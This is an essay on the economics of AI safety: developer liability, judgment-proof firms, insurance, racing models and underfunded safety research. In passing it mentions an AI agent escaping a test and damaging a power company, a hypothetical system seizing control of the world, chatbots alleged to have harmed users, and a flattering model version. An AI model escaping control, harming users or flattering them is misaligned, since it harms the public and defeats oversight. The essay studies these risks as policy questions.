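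Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, has proposed protecting developers from liability for other people's misuse if they follow the rules of a licensed private body. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains, a developer would lose this protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Lawmakers could also limit full protection to smaller incidents, for example those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. Developers would have a strong reason to meet the private body's standards but little reason to exceed them. If developers could choose between several bodies, the bodies might compete to be lenient, as the vehicle testing centres did. To guard against this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence.

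Contracts also protect software makers from liability. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work?* describes how American courts stopped letting manufacturers of physical goods disclaim responsibility for injuries, while software companies can still do so through terms that consumers have little power to negotiate. These terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so liability can protect third parties, such as a stranger whose systems the customer's AI agent breaks into, better than it protects buyers.

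### A company that can't pay

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages for a harm, so the threat of damages doesn't fully deter it. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Ball in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball valued Anthropic at $800 billion. Even if victims could collect all of that, they would recover only 16 percent of their losses, and the company would pay no more if the attack were ten times worse.

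If such an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company expects to pay at most $80 million. Baker thinks the $80 million figure is too high, because much of a company's market value is goodwill that would disappear before victims could collect it. He assumes that a $400 billion claim would be enough to bankrupt the company, which cuts its expected loss to $40 million a year, or 8 percent of the expected harm.

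Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to prevent catastrophes. Baker objects that the incentive is large, though still too small, and that the shortfall can be estimated. In his illustration, every $20 million of safety spending cuts the chance of an attack tenfold. The company would spend $13.3 million, leaving about $109 million of expected damage. The best amount for society would be $35.2 million, leaving $8.7 million. The extra $22 million would prevent about $100 million of expected damage, but most of that saving would go to people outside the company. These results depend on figures Baker invented for the chance of an attack and the effect of safety spending.

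A large developer could pay for some disasters but not the largest. Lawfare puts the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. A company worth $800 billion could in principle pay for Katrina six times over, but for only 5 percent of the pandemic. A start-up worth $1 billion couldn't pay for either. So the same law deters a rich developer more than a poor one, and a small company offering risky systems gains an advantage over rivals that have more to lose.

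In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". These include extinction and any disaster that stops the courts from functioning. They also include a disaster that kills a million people, because neither the company nor any plausible insurance policy could pay the damages.

### Making companies pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a form of punitive damages that would make companies pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster before one happens. As he explains in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, if a system caused a small harm in a way that could easily have become such a disaster, the court would add damages for the risk the company took. For example, if an agent escaped from a test and did $50 million of damage to an electricity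 company, but could have shut down the national grid, its developer would also pay for the risk of a shutdown.

In Ball's example, the company expects to pay $80 million a year towards $500 million of expected harm, so awards for near misses would have to add $420 million a year to its expected costs. If a near miss has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the award would have to be $42 billion, which a company worth $800 billion could pay. But if near misses are as rare as the catastrophe itself, the award would have to be $4.2 trillion, which the company couldn't pay. The proposal therefore works only for dangers that usually cause near misses before a catastrophe.

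Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing a catastrophe. For instance, a developer could train its agents not to attempt the clumsy break-ins that victims notice, but leave a rarer, more dangerous fault in place. Courts could reduce this problem by awarding higher damages when the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. But they would need to understand how the two failures are connected, and the developer would know more about that than anyone else in court.

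Someone also has to estimate how close the near miss came to causing harm. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for severe AI risks. Such exercises would help a court estimate the size of the loss, since engineers can work out what a blackout would cost, but the chance that an escaped agent would have caused one is much more uncertain.

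The legal obstacle is even larger. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Punitive damages of $42 billion on top of $50 million in compensation would be 840 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that his proposals are far more controversial than his account of existing law, though he thinks most critics doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that his proposals are politically feasible.

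Weil and his critics also disagree about how much to rely on the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. His argument is strongest for harms that leave a solvent defendant and a victim who can sue. Only a rule that applies before release is certain to take effect in time to address a disaster that comes without warning.

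### Who else could pay?

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes making rival developers pay whatever the company at fault can't. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this "shared residual liability" as copying American schemes in which insurers cover a failed competitor's debts. Five companies worth $800 billion each could together pay up to $4 trillion of the damage in Ball's example, or 80 percent, compared with 16 percent for one company alone.

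However, the company at fault would still lose no more than its own $800 billion, so the scheme wouldn't give it a stronger direct reason to be careful. The other four would have a reason to monitor it, but to do so they would need access to a competitor's secrets and permission under antitrust law. A careful company could also go bankrupt because of a careless one, which seems unfair and might discourage new companies from entering the market.

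*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover catastrophic damage and charge every developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. For a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of $5 trillion in damage, the fee would be $500 million a year. Developers would pay in advance, so it wouldn't matter that they couldn't pay for the damage afterwards. If a developer can lower its fee by making its models safer, it has a reason to do so every year.

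The fee is hard to set. If the chance is really 1 in a million, the right fee is only $5 million. Trout proposes asking experts, including the developers, to estimate the chance, and scoring their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method gives respondents a reason to be honest by rewarding answers that are more common than respondents predicted. But a developer that could save hundreds of millions of dollars in fees might care more about a low estimate than about its score. Even honest experts could all be wrong about an event that has never happened.

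### When do insurers reduce risk?

Weil's current proposal would also require developers to carry private insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). This would make more money available to compensate victims, but insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to prevent accidents that its insurer will pay for. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

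Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. Testing that costs $3 million would halve the chance and cut the expected loss by $5 million, so without insurance the developer tests. If it buys full cover for a flat $10 million premium, testing saves it nothing. If the insurer inspects the testing and charges developers that test $5 million, the developer again has a reason to test.

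In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can adjust premiums, monitor customers, make them pay part of each loss, refuse cover to those who ignore safety standards, and pay for safety research. Trout collects cases where such measures worked and others where insurers underpriced risk to win customers, accepted token compliance, or encouraged clients to hide information from possible opponents in court.

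Trout expects insurance to help little with small risks or with accidents that mainly hurt the customer, since the market already encourages care there. Insurance can do more about rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers don't punish the company enough for them and its managers tend to be overconfident. He finds several other reasons for AI developers to take too little care, including the race for market share and how easily competitors can benefit from one another's safety research.

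Whether insurers would correct these problems depends on how the market is organised. If several insurers compete for a handful of AI companies, the companies may choose the one that scrutinises them least. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders. Under his proposal, the law would require major developers to buy cover for catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. It would also bar them from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because then no outsider would have money at stake. He thinks a broad requirement to insure every AI product would be worse.

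Because an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, it has no extra financial reason to prevent accidents that exceed it. If the law required $10 billion of cover, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $10 billion accident as in Ball's $5 trillion attack, and its payment would cover 0.2 percent of the attack's damage. The requirement would reduce catastrophic risk mainly if the precautions that prevent a $10 billion accident also prevent worse ones. A mutual has another weakness, which is that the companies it inspects also own it. Although they would share the cost of one another's accidents, they would have a common interest in low premiums and lenient inspections.

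Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI systems, and could benefit if more companies had to buy insurance. The article says the company didn't pay for the research.

### The law at the end of 2026

Most of the prominent American injury cases concern chatbot users. Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case in 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, before any jury or appeal court had decided what a chatbot's maker owes its users.

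OpenAI faces a growing number of suits. In June 2026 another parent alleged that its chatbot hadn't done enough to prevent their child's suicide (Washenko, 2026, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*). A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are all allegations, and the filings don't show how often plaintiffs will win.

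Developers have nonetheless changed their products while facing such claims. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Newspapers and regulators were also pressing both companies, so it is impossible to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. This matters most for agents, whose developers might otherwise argue that nobody told the agent to break into a computer system. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

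The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

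The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, and it exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of the remaining claims easier, by giving victims access to evidence and presuming a causal link in certain cases where a company was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law still governs claims that fall outside the directive.

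Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish technical details about their models. The RISE Act would give developers a reason to disclose more, but it would also reduce what they expect to pay when a disclosed weakness hurts somebody.

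Insurers are also divided over whether to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, however, sell policies that protect businesses when their AI systems make mistakes. These policies mostly cover everyday failures, where Trout thinks insurance adds least.

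Liability now gives developers a real incentive to prevent serious injuries to individual users. The victims are identifiable, a saved conversation can show what the system told them, and a large company can pay. The incentive is probably also strong when an agent does costly damage to a business that can trace the damage to the agent. But one award of $50 million would be only 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a developer will make an expensive fix only if it expects many such claims. A developer can reasonably expect to pay for much less than the harm it helped to cause when small losses are spread over millions of people, or when someone else misuses the model to commit a crime. In a catastrophe, it would run out of money before it had paid for all the harm.

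## When does competition make developers cut safety?

A developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes still has some reason to be careful. Competition weakens that reason if the developer can gain a lot by hurrying. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how much one more unit of effort raises a company's chance of winning if its rivals' effort stays the same.

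Pressure in this sense is high between close rivals. It is low when luck decides the winner, or when a company is so far ahead or behind that extra effort changes nothing. Suppose first place is worth $1 billion. If skipping a month of testing raises a company's chance of being first from 50 to 60 percent in a close race, skipping it is worth $100 million. If the company has a long lead and skipping the month raises its chance only from 97 to 98 percent, skipping it is worth $10 million.

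Competition threatens some kinds of safety work and rewards others. If customers choose the supplier whose product makes the fewest errors, preventing errors helps a company win, which is why competing client firms in Tsoy's model spend so much on it. Dafoe therefore suggests that "safety", in discussions of racing, should mean the precautions that don't help a company win. He adds that a race can erode these precautions even when nobody outside it is at risk, because people will accept danger to themselves to keep up. When one competitor raises its chance of winning, it lowers the others' chances, so together they put more into winning than they would if they could agree on a limit. The problem is worse when the race also harms outsiders.

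### A small model of a race

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers describe no actual industry. Each of *N* firms puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability *x*, and the firm loses the prize. When the other firms each choose *x*, a firm that chooses *y* can expect to collect this fraction of the prize:

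*y*(1 − *y*) / (*y* + (*N* − 1)*x*).

The firm chooses the *y* that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, and then setting *y* equal to *x* because the firms are all alike, gives *N*(1 − 2*x*) = 1 − *x*. Rearranged, that is

*x* = (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1).

With two firms, each puts a third of its resources into speed, and the chance of disaster is one third. Both figures rise to two fifths with three firms and about 47 percent with ten, and they approach one half as more firms join. They don't go higher because a firm with many rivals wins roughly in proportion to its speed, so it does best by maximising *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the share of its resources it puts into speed. If it put in more than half, it would lose more from disasters than it gained from winning more often. A firm with no rivals would spend next to nothing on speed because it would win anyway.

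Two firms would both do better if they agreed to put only 10 percent into speed, since each could then expect 0.45 of the prize instead of 0.33. But the agreement wouldn't last without enforcement, because a firm that secretly put 23 percent into speed could expect 0.54 of the prize, while the firm that kept to the agreement could expect only 0.27.

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the winner's own precautions determine whether it causes a disaster. The paper found that extra teams and greater enmity between teams can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it found that the danger also increases when teams know more about one another. A team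 that knows a rival is just ahead can see that taking fewer precautions might change the result, whereas it couldn't be sure of gaining anything if it didn't know where it stood.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

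The small model shows the same shift. Suppose an industry has 60 units of resources, split equally among its firms. Two firms would together put 20 units into speed and 40 into safety. Three firms would put 24 into speed and 36 into safety, and ten firms would put about 28 into speed and 32 into safety. Going from two firms to ten therefore cuts the resources for safety by a fifth, even though the industry's total resources stay the same.

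In their second result, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of competitors is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk of catastrophe is so high that the expected value of success is negative, yet the firms keep racing.

Here is an example, with invented figures, of how this can be rational. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, and every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the winner's system has a 30 percent chance of causing one, the winner's expected payoff is 70 − 90 = −20, so it would be better off if nobody built the system. But if a rival wins, the firm gets no prize and still faces the same risk, so its expected payoff is −90. The firm keeps racing because winning is 70 better than losing. With these figures, winning has a positive expected payoff only while the risk is below 25 percent, so the critical market size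 is the number of firms that pushes the risk past that point.

Wioletta Dziuda explains the result similarly in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita work. She says a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. The account suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions of dollars in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm might support industry-wide regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that also slows its rivals reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

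In this example, a worse catastrophe wouldn't make winning less attractive compared with losing. If it cost each firm 3,000 instead of 300, winning would be worth −830 and losing −900, still a difference of 70. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion about the timing of deployment. Because the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, its size cancels out of each one's decision and doesn't deter anyone from racing.

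But the example keeps the risk at 30 percent whatever the firms do. A firm that can make its own system safer has more reason to do so when a catastrophe would harm it more. A larger potential disaster might therefore make each firm more careful without making it less eager to be first.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers can then do more safety work alongside their other research. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three developers, even if it would reduce the risk in a more crowded one. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the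 number of competitors with support for those that remain. In the model, a cautious government-backed project could also provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to slow down.

A single firm can sometimes improve matters by committing to more safety, provided that its rivals believe the commitment and so have less need to hurry. In the small model with two firms, if one firm could bind itself to put 28 percent of its resources into speed instead of 33, its rival would choose 32 percent. The first firm's expected share of the prize would rise slightly, from 0.333 to 0.337, and its rival's would rise to 0.363.

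If the first firm bound itself to 20 percent, the chance of disaster would fall to 25 percent, but its own expected share would fall to 0.327. A firm that cares only about profit would therefore make the smaller commitment, which reduces the chance of disaster from 33 to 30 percent. In Gan's model of three laboratories, rivals also slow only part of the way when one laboratory holds back.

### Releasing too early, and waiting for someone else to go first

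A developer can also save time by releasing a finished product before testing it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this decision over two periods. A firm can release its system in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it.

The firm doesn't know whether its system is safe. It earns a profit in each period if it releases a safe system, but an unsafe one causes a catastrophe. The firm then pays damages and withdraws the product, so the harm doesn't continue into the second period. Testing never wrongly flags a safe system, but it may miss a dangerous one. If the firm waits, it loses a period of sales but has a chance to find the fault before anyone gets hurt.

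#### How much should the firm pay for a catastrophe?

Choi and colleagues begin with a single firm. Let its profit from a safe system be 1 per period, the benefit to users *C*, the harm from a catastrophe *D*, and the firm's liability *L*. The firm weighs a gain of 1 against a loss of *L*. Society weighs a gain of 1 + *C* against a loss of *D*. The firm will choose the same release date as society would if the two ratios are equal, which requires

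*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

If users gain $3 for every dollar of profit, the firm collects a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait too long to release, because it collects only part of the benefit. The earlier worked example, in which the best outcome required the developer to bear all the harm, left out benefits to users.

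Even a lower share may be more than a company can pay. In Dean Ball's example of a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, a quarter of the damage would be $1.25 trillion, which is more than the $800 billion the company was worth. A court would also need to know *C* to apply the formula, and *C* is hard to measure when many users pay nothing.

#### Why two firms might both release too early

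Now suppose there are two firms. If both release at the same time, they split the market and the liability equally. If one releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to the trouble of switching suppliers, the data an early firm collects from its users, and the help its better model gives its research.

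An invented numerical example shows how the advantage of releasing first can outweigh the benefit of caution, even when testing is perfect. Each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs 500 in damages. The first firm to release keeps 80 percent of the market. The two periods count equally.

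Releasing without testing loses an average of 20 in the first period, because it has an 80 percent chance of earning 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 500. A perfect test would reveal everything that early release does, so the two firms would make the most money between them by waiting.

The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods, first when the two systems' risks are unrelated and then when they have a correlation of 0.5.

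| What the firms do | Unrelated risks | Correlated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 48 | 44 |
| This firm releases early, its rival waits | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| This firm waits, its rival releases early | 28.8 | 22.4 |
| Both release early | 38 | 34 |

In the second row with unrelated risks, the firm expects to lose 20 in the first period. In the second period, it earns 80 if both systems are safe (a 64 percent chance) and 100 if only its own is safe (a 16 percent chance). Altogether it expects to earn −20 + 51.2 + 16 = 47.2.

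With correlated risks, each firm earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does. It earns 45.6 instead of 44 if the rival waits, and 34 instead of 22.4 if the rival also releases early. Both firms therefore release untested systems and earn 34 each, when they could have earned 44 each by waiting. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2019 paper, with waiting as the cooperative choice.

With unrelated risks, the firm prefers to wait if its rival waits, but not if its rival releases. Choi and colleagues call early release in this situation a race driven by the fear of missing out. The firm has more reason to release if its rival does because the two would then share the first period's losses, so each expects to lose 10 instead of 20. The firms could both wait or both release, but by the inequality from the 2019 paper, the firm should wait only if it thinks there is more than a 92 percent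 chance that its rival will.

#### Why similar technologies make this likelier

The correlation matters because going first helps a firm only if both systems turn out to be safe. If only one is safe, its developer gets the whole market no matter who was first. In the example, correlation raises the chance that both systems are safe from 64 to 72 percent, so a firm that goes first is more likely to have a rival to keep out.

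Choi and colleagues think AI developers' risks are probably correlated, because many systems rely on a few similar underlying models. They suggest public support for open models, which would weaken first-mover advantages by giving customers cheaper alternatives, and wider access to computing power and data, so that researchers can try different approaches. The first proposal could partly work against the second, because if more companies build on the same open models, their products may have the same faults.

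A smaller first-mover advantage would solve the problem in the example. If the first firm kept 60 percent of the market instead of 80, both firms would do better by waiting, even with correlated risks.

Liability set by the formula would not be enough. Suppose users gain 3 for every unit of profit and a catastrophe costs society 2,000, so the formula sets the firms' liability at 500. With correlated risks, early release by both firms reduces their combined profit by 20 and costs society 80 in total. Both still release early, because liability aligns their joint interest with society's but leaves each firm a reason to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues conclude that a government might need to block premature releases directly, and they mention the EU's AI Act as an example of risk-based rules.

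#### When nobody wants to go first

Competition can also delay a release. If two firms' systems are nearly identical, each firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to the other's, so each would prefer that the other take the risk of releasing first.

Suppose the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25 percent chance of being unsafe. Testing catches only 70 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market. Profits and damages are as before. If one firm releases early, it expects to lose 5 over the two periods. The other enters only if the first system was safe, and expects to gain 30. If both wait and rely on testing, each expects to gain about 6. So neither goes first, although together they would expect to earn 25 if one did, compared with about 11 if both wait.

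The firms lose money by waiting, but their delay may not hurt the public. Choi and colleagues show that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. In that case, a firm that waits in order to free-ride on its rival's experiment protects people who have no say in the decision.

Choi and colleagues also find that firms' behavior depends on how likely a system is to be unsafe. At lower levels of risk, firms with a strong enough first-mover advantage release too early. At higher levels, they hold back to learn from each other. At the highest levels, they would not release early even if they could coordinate. So the most obviously dangerous products are not the most prone to a race. Better testing doesn't reliably prevent a race either. In most of the cases the researchers study, more accurate tests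 first make the problem worse and then better, or the reverse.

The model assumes that a firm finds out within one period whether its system is safe, and can then withdraw it. This fits the flattering version of GPT-4o fairly well, since OpenAI replaced it within days. It fits less well if a fault takes years to appear or if nobody can recall the system. The firms in the model also can't spend money to make a system safer, an option Choi and colleagues leave for later research. Their results therefore apply only to safety investment that takes the form of delay.

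### Could more rivals make everyone more careful?

In Polborn's (2025) model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a race between two competitors is the most dangerous, and further competitors make everyone more careful. His paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda a year later reached a very different conclusion about the number of competitors.

Each player in this model decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player goes past some unknown limit, all the players suffer a catastrophe. The risk to everyone therefore depends on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a player with more powerful technology is more likely to win.

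All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. If everyone else is as reckless as possible, the last player gains nothing by being more careful. Polborn mostly considers the safest outcome that the players could sustain, which they might reach if they moved one after another.

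The player that most wants to win determines how safe this outcome can be, because it has the strongest reason to break away from the others. Persuading every other player to value safety more would not make a safer outcome possible. This weakens the hope that a few responsible companies can restrain an industry by example.

Let *π* be the value of the prize to that player, where the loss from a catastrophe is 1. Polborn illustrates the range of attitudes with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Some physicists feared that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton wrote that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity. Someone who held strictly to that view would have a *π* of zero. Let *α* measure how much having stronger technology raises a player's chance of winning. A player that is 5 percent stronger than its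 only rival wins 51 percent of the time when *α* is 1 and 81 percent of the time when *α* is 30.

If the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, and some restraint is possible at all, Polborn's formula for the chance of a catastrophe simplifies to

(*N* − 1)*απ* / ((*N* − 1)*απ* + *N*² + *Nπ*).

Suppose two players compete for a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is about 2 percent when *α* is 1, 7 percent when it is 3, and 42 percent when it is 30. The players fear the catastrophe equally in all three cases, but they take far greater risks when *α* is 30 because a slight advantage is then nearly enough to win, which is what Dafoe means by high competitive pressure.

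The pressure to cut safety falls as more players join, because each player gains less from recklessness while risking almost as much. With *α* at 1, a player that increases its strength by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points against one rival, but by only 0.09 points against nine. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", so the damage a player would suffer in a catastrophe hardly changes as the group grows.

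This result holds only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. Polborn considers this a mild assumption, since someone who valued them equally would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and the end of the world.

### Why the models disagree

Although their conclusions differ, Polborn's model and the small model at the start of this section give the same result when the players lose only the prize in a catastrophe and *α* is 1. Polborn's formula then becomes (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1), and extra rivals increase the danger. The effect of competition therefore depends partly on whether a firm has more to lose than its chance of winning. That chance shrinks as rivals join, so a firm that cares about nothing else has less to protect.

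But whether a large fixed loss reverses the result also depends on whose carelessness causes the catastrophe. Suppose every firm loses ten times the value of the prize in a catastrophe, on top of the prize itself. If only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the small model gives a risk of (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1 + 10*N*). If the most reckless firm can cause it without winning, Polborn's formula applies.

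| Loss besides the prize | Whose carelessness sets the risk | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Winner or most reckless firm | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| Ten times the prize | Winner | 4.3% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Ten times the prize | Most reckless firm | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

When only the winner can cause a catastrophe, a firm's own carelessness matters only if it wins. In a field of ten, it can reason that another firm will probably win, so its own shortcuts probably won't matter. When the most reckless firm determines the risk of catastrophe, a firm that becomes the most reckless certainly endangers itself, however many competitors it has.

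Real AI dangers include both kinds. An agent that escapes from a test can do damage whether or not its developer is ahead. A system powerful enough to take control of the world would more likely come from whichever developer reached that level first. A third possibility is that every developer adds a danger of its own. Each may then race less hard as rivals join, but in Gan's calculations the total danger still rises because there are more developers whose systems could go wrong.

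The models also differ in how a new firm affects the resources available to others. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, so a new competitor leaves the others with less. Polborn's main model has no such pool, and restraint carries no direct penalty. Careful players become less powerful, but they never run short of staff or computing power for safety work. A start-up that hires researchers away from existing laboratories resembles the first case, while one that brings new investors and new data centres is closer to the second.

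In most of these models, each firm chooses once, without seeing how its rivals respond. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. If the danger is moderate, the same firms could end up either racing or holding back, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race. If the firms can hide their most capable systems for a while, restraint becomes harder, because one can build a lead before the other notices.

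When firms can respond to each other, knowing that a rival is close lets each hold back when the other does and makes it less rewarding to speed up in secret. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse for a race in which each team chooses its precautions once. In that race, a team that knows a rival is close mainly learns how much it could gain by cutting precautions.

A regulator deciding whether to let two of three leading developers merge therefore couldn't judge the effect on safety from the number of firms alone. In the second row of the table, the merger would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5.7 to 4.3 percent. In the third, it would increase the risk from 2.1 to 2.3 percent. Both changes are much smaller than the effect of *α* in Polborn's model, where making a slight technical lead more decisive raised the risk from 2 to 42 percent with the same number of firms. A rule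 that made a brief lead less valuable by making it easier for customers to switch suppliers might do more for safety than a decision about the merger.

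## Is safety a public good that developers underfund?

When a developer makes AI safer, its competitors share the benefit. If its researchers publish a better way to detect deception in a model, rival developers can use the method without paying for it. If it avoids causing a catastrophe, everyone else is spared too, including its rivals. Safety knowledge and freedom from catastrophe are both public goods, so economic theory predicts that developers will pay for too little of each. One developer can produce safety knowledge for the whole industry, but freedom from catastrophe depends on every developer's caution.

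### Safety knowledge

Suppose there are five developers, each unit of safety research costs 1, and *R* units are worth 4√*R* to each developer, whoever pays. Quadrupling the research doubles the benefit. A developer that funds the research alone will stop at *R* = 4, where its benefit from one more unit, 2/√*R*, equals the unit's cost. It then gets 8 for a cost of 4, and the other four get 8 each for nothing. No developer has a reason to buy a fifth unit, because it would get back less than the unit costs.

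The research is worth 20√*R* to all five developers together, and the best amount for them to spend as a group is 100. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay 20 and get 40. Developers acting separately therefore fund only 4 percent of the amount that is best for the group, before counting any benefit to the public.

The shortfall is smaller when one developer has much more to gain than the others. If the largest gets 12√*R* and the other four get 2√*R* each, the largest will pay for 36 units by itself. Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". In a 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states. A great power might enforce safety standards for its own benefit and thereby protect other countries, but acting alone could provoke its rivals to race.

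A developer can also keep its discoveries secret. Suppose secrecy doubles its return to 8√*R*, because a safer product wins customers from rivals. It then pays for 16 units of research instead of 4. If all five developers do this, the customers they win from one another cancel out, but each developer's research gives it protection worth 16 instead of 8. Together they pay for 80 units instead of 4, and some of that spending goes to making the same discoveries five times.

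A rule that forced developers to publish would therefore prevent a lot of duplicated work but could leave their systems less safe. Blomquist and colleagues raise a similar worry about treating safety as a global public good. If society expects companies to pay for safety advances and then share them, companies may invest in fewer.

Secrets also tend to leak, and AI researchers have a tradition of publishing early and sharing code. According to Blomquist and colleagues, patents and similar protections may restrict new work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but only temporarily. Safety researchers also have to compete with product teams for chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) quotes a researcher who wrote in a resignation post, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute".

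### Which safety research pays?

A company still benefits from research it publishes. Many researchers want to publish, so a company that lets them may find it easier to hire. Outsiders improve published methods and find mistakes in them. Publishing can also raise a company's standing with customers and governments. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design, and AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* cites Volvo as a company whose bet on safety succeeded.

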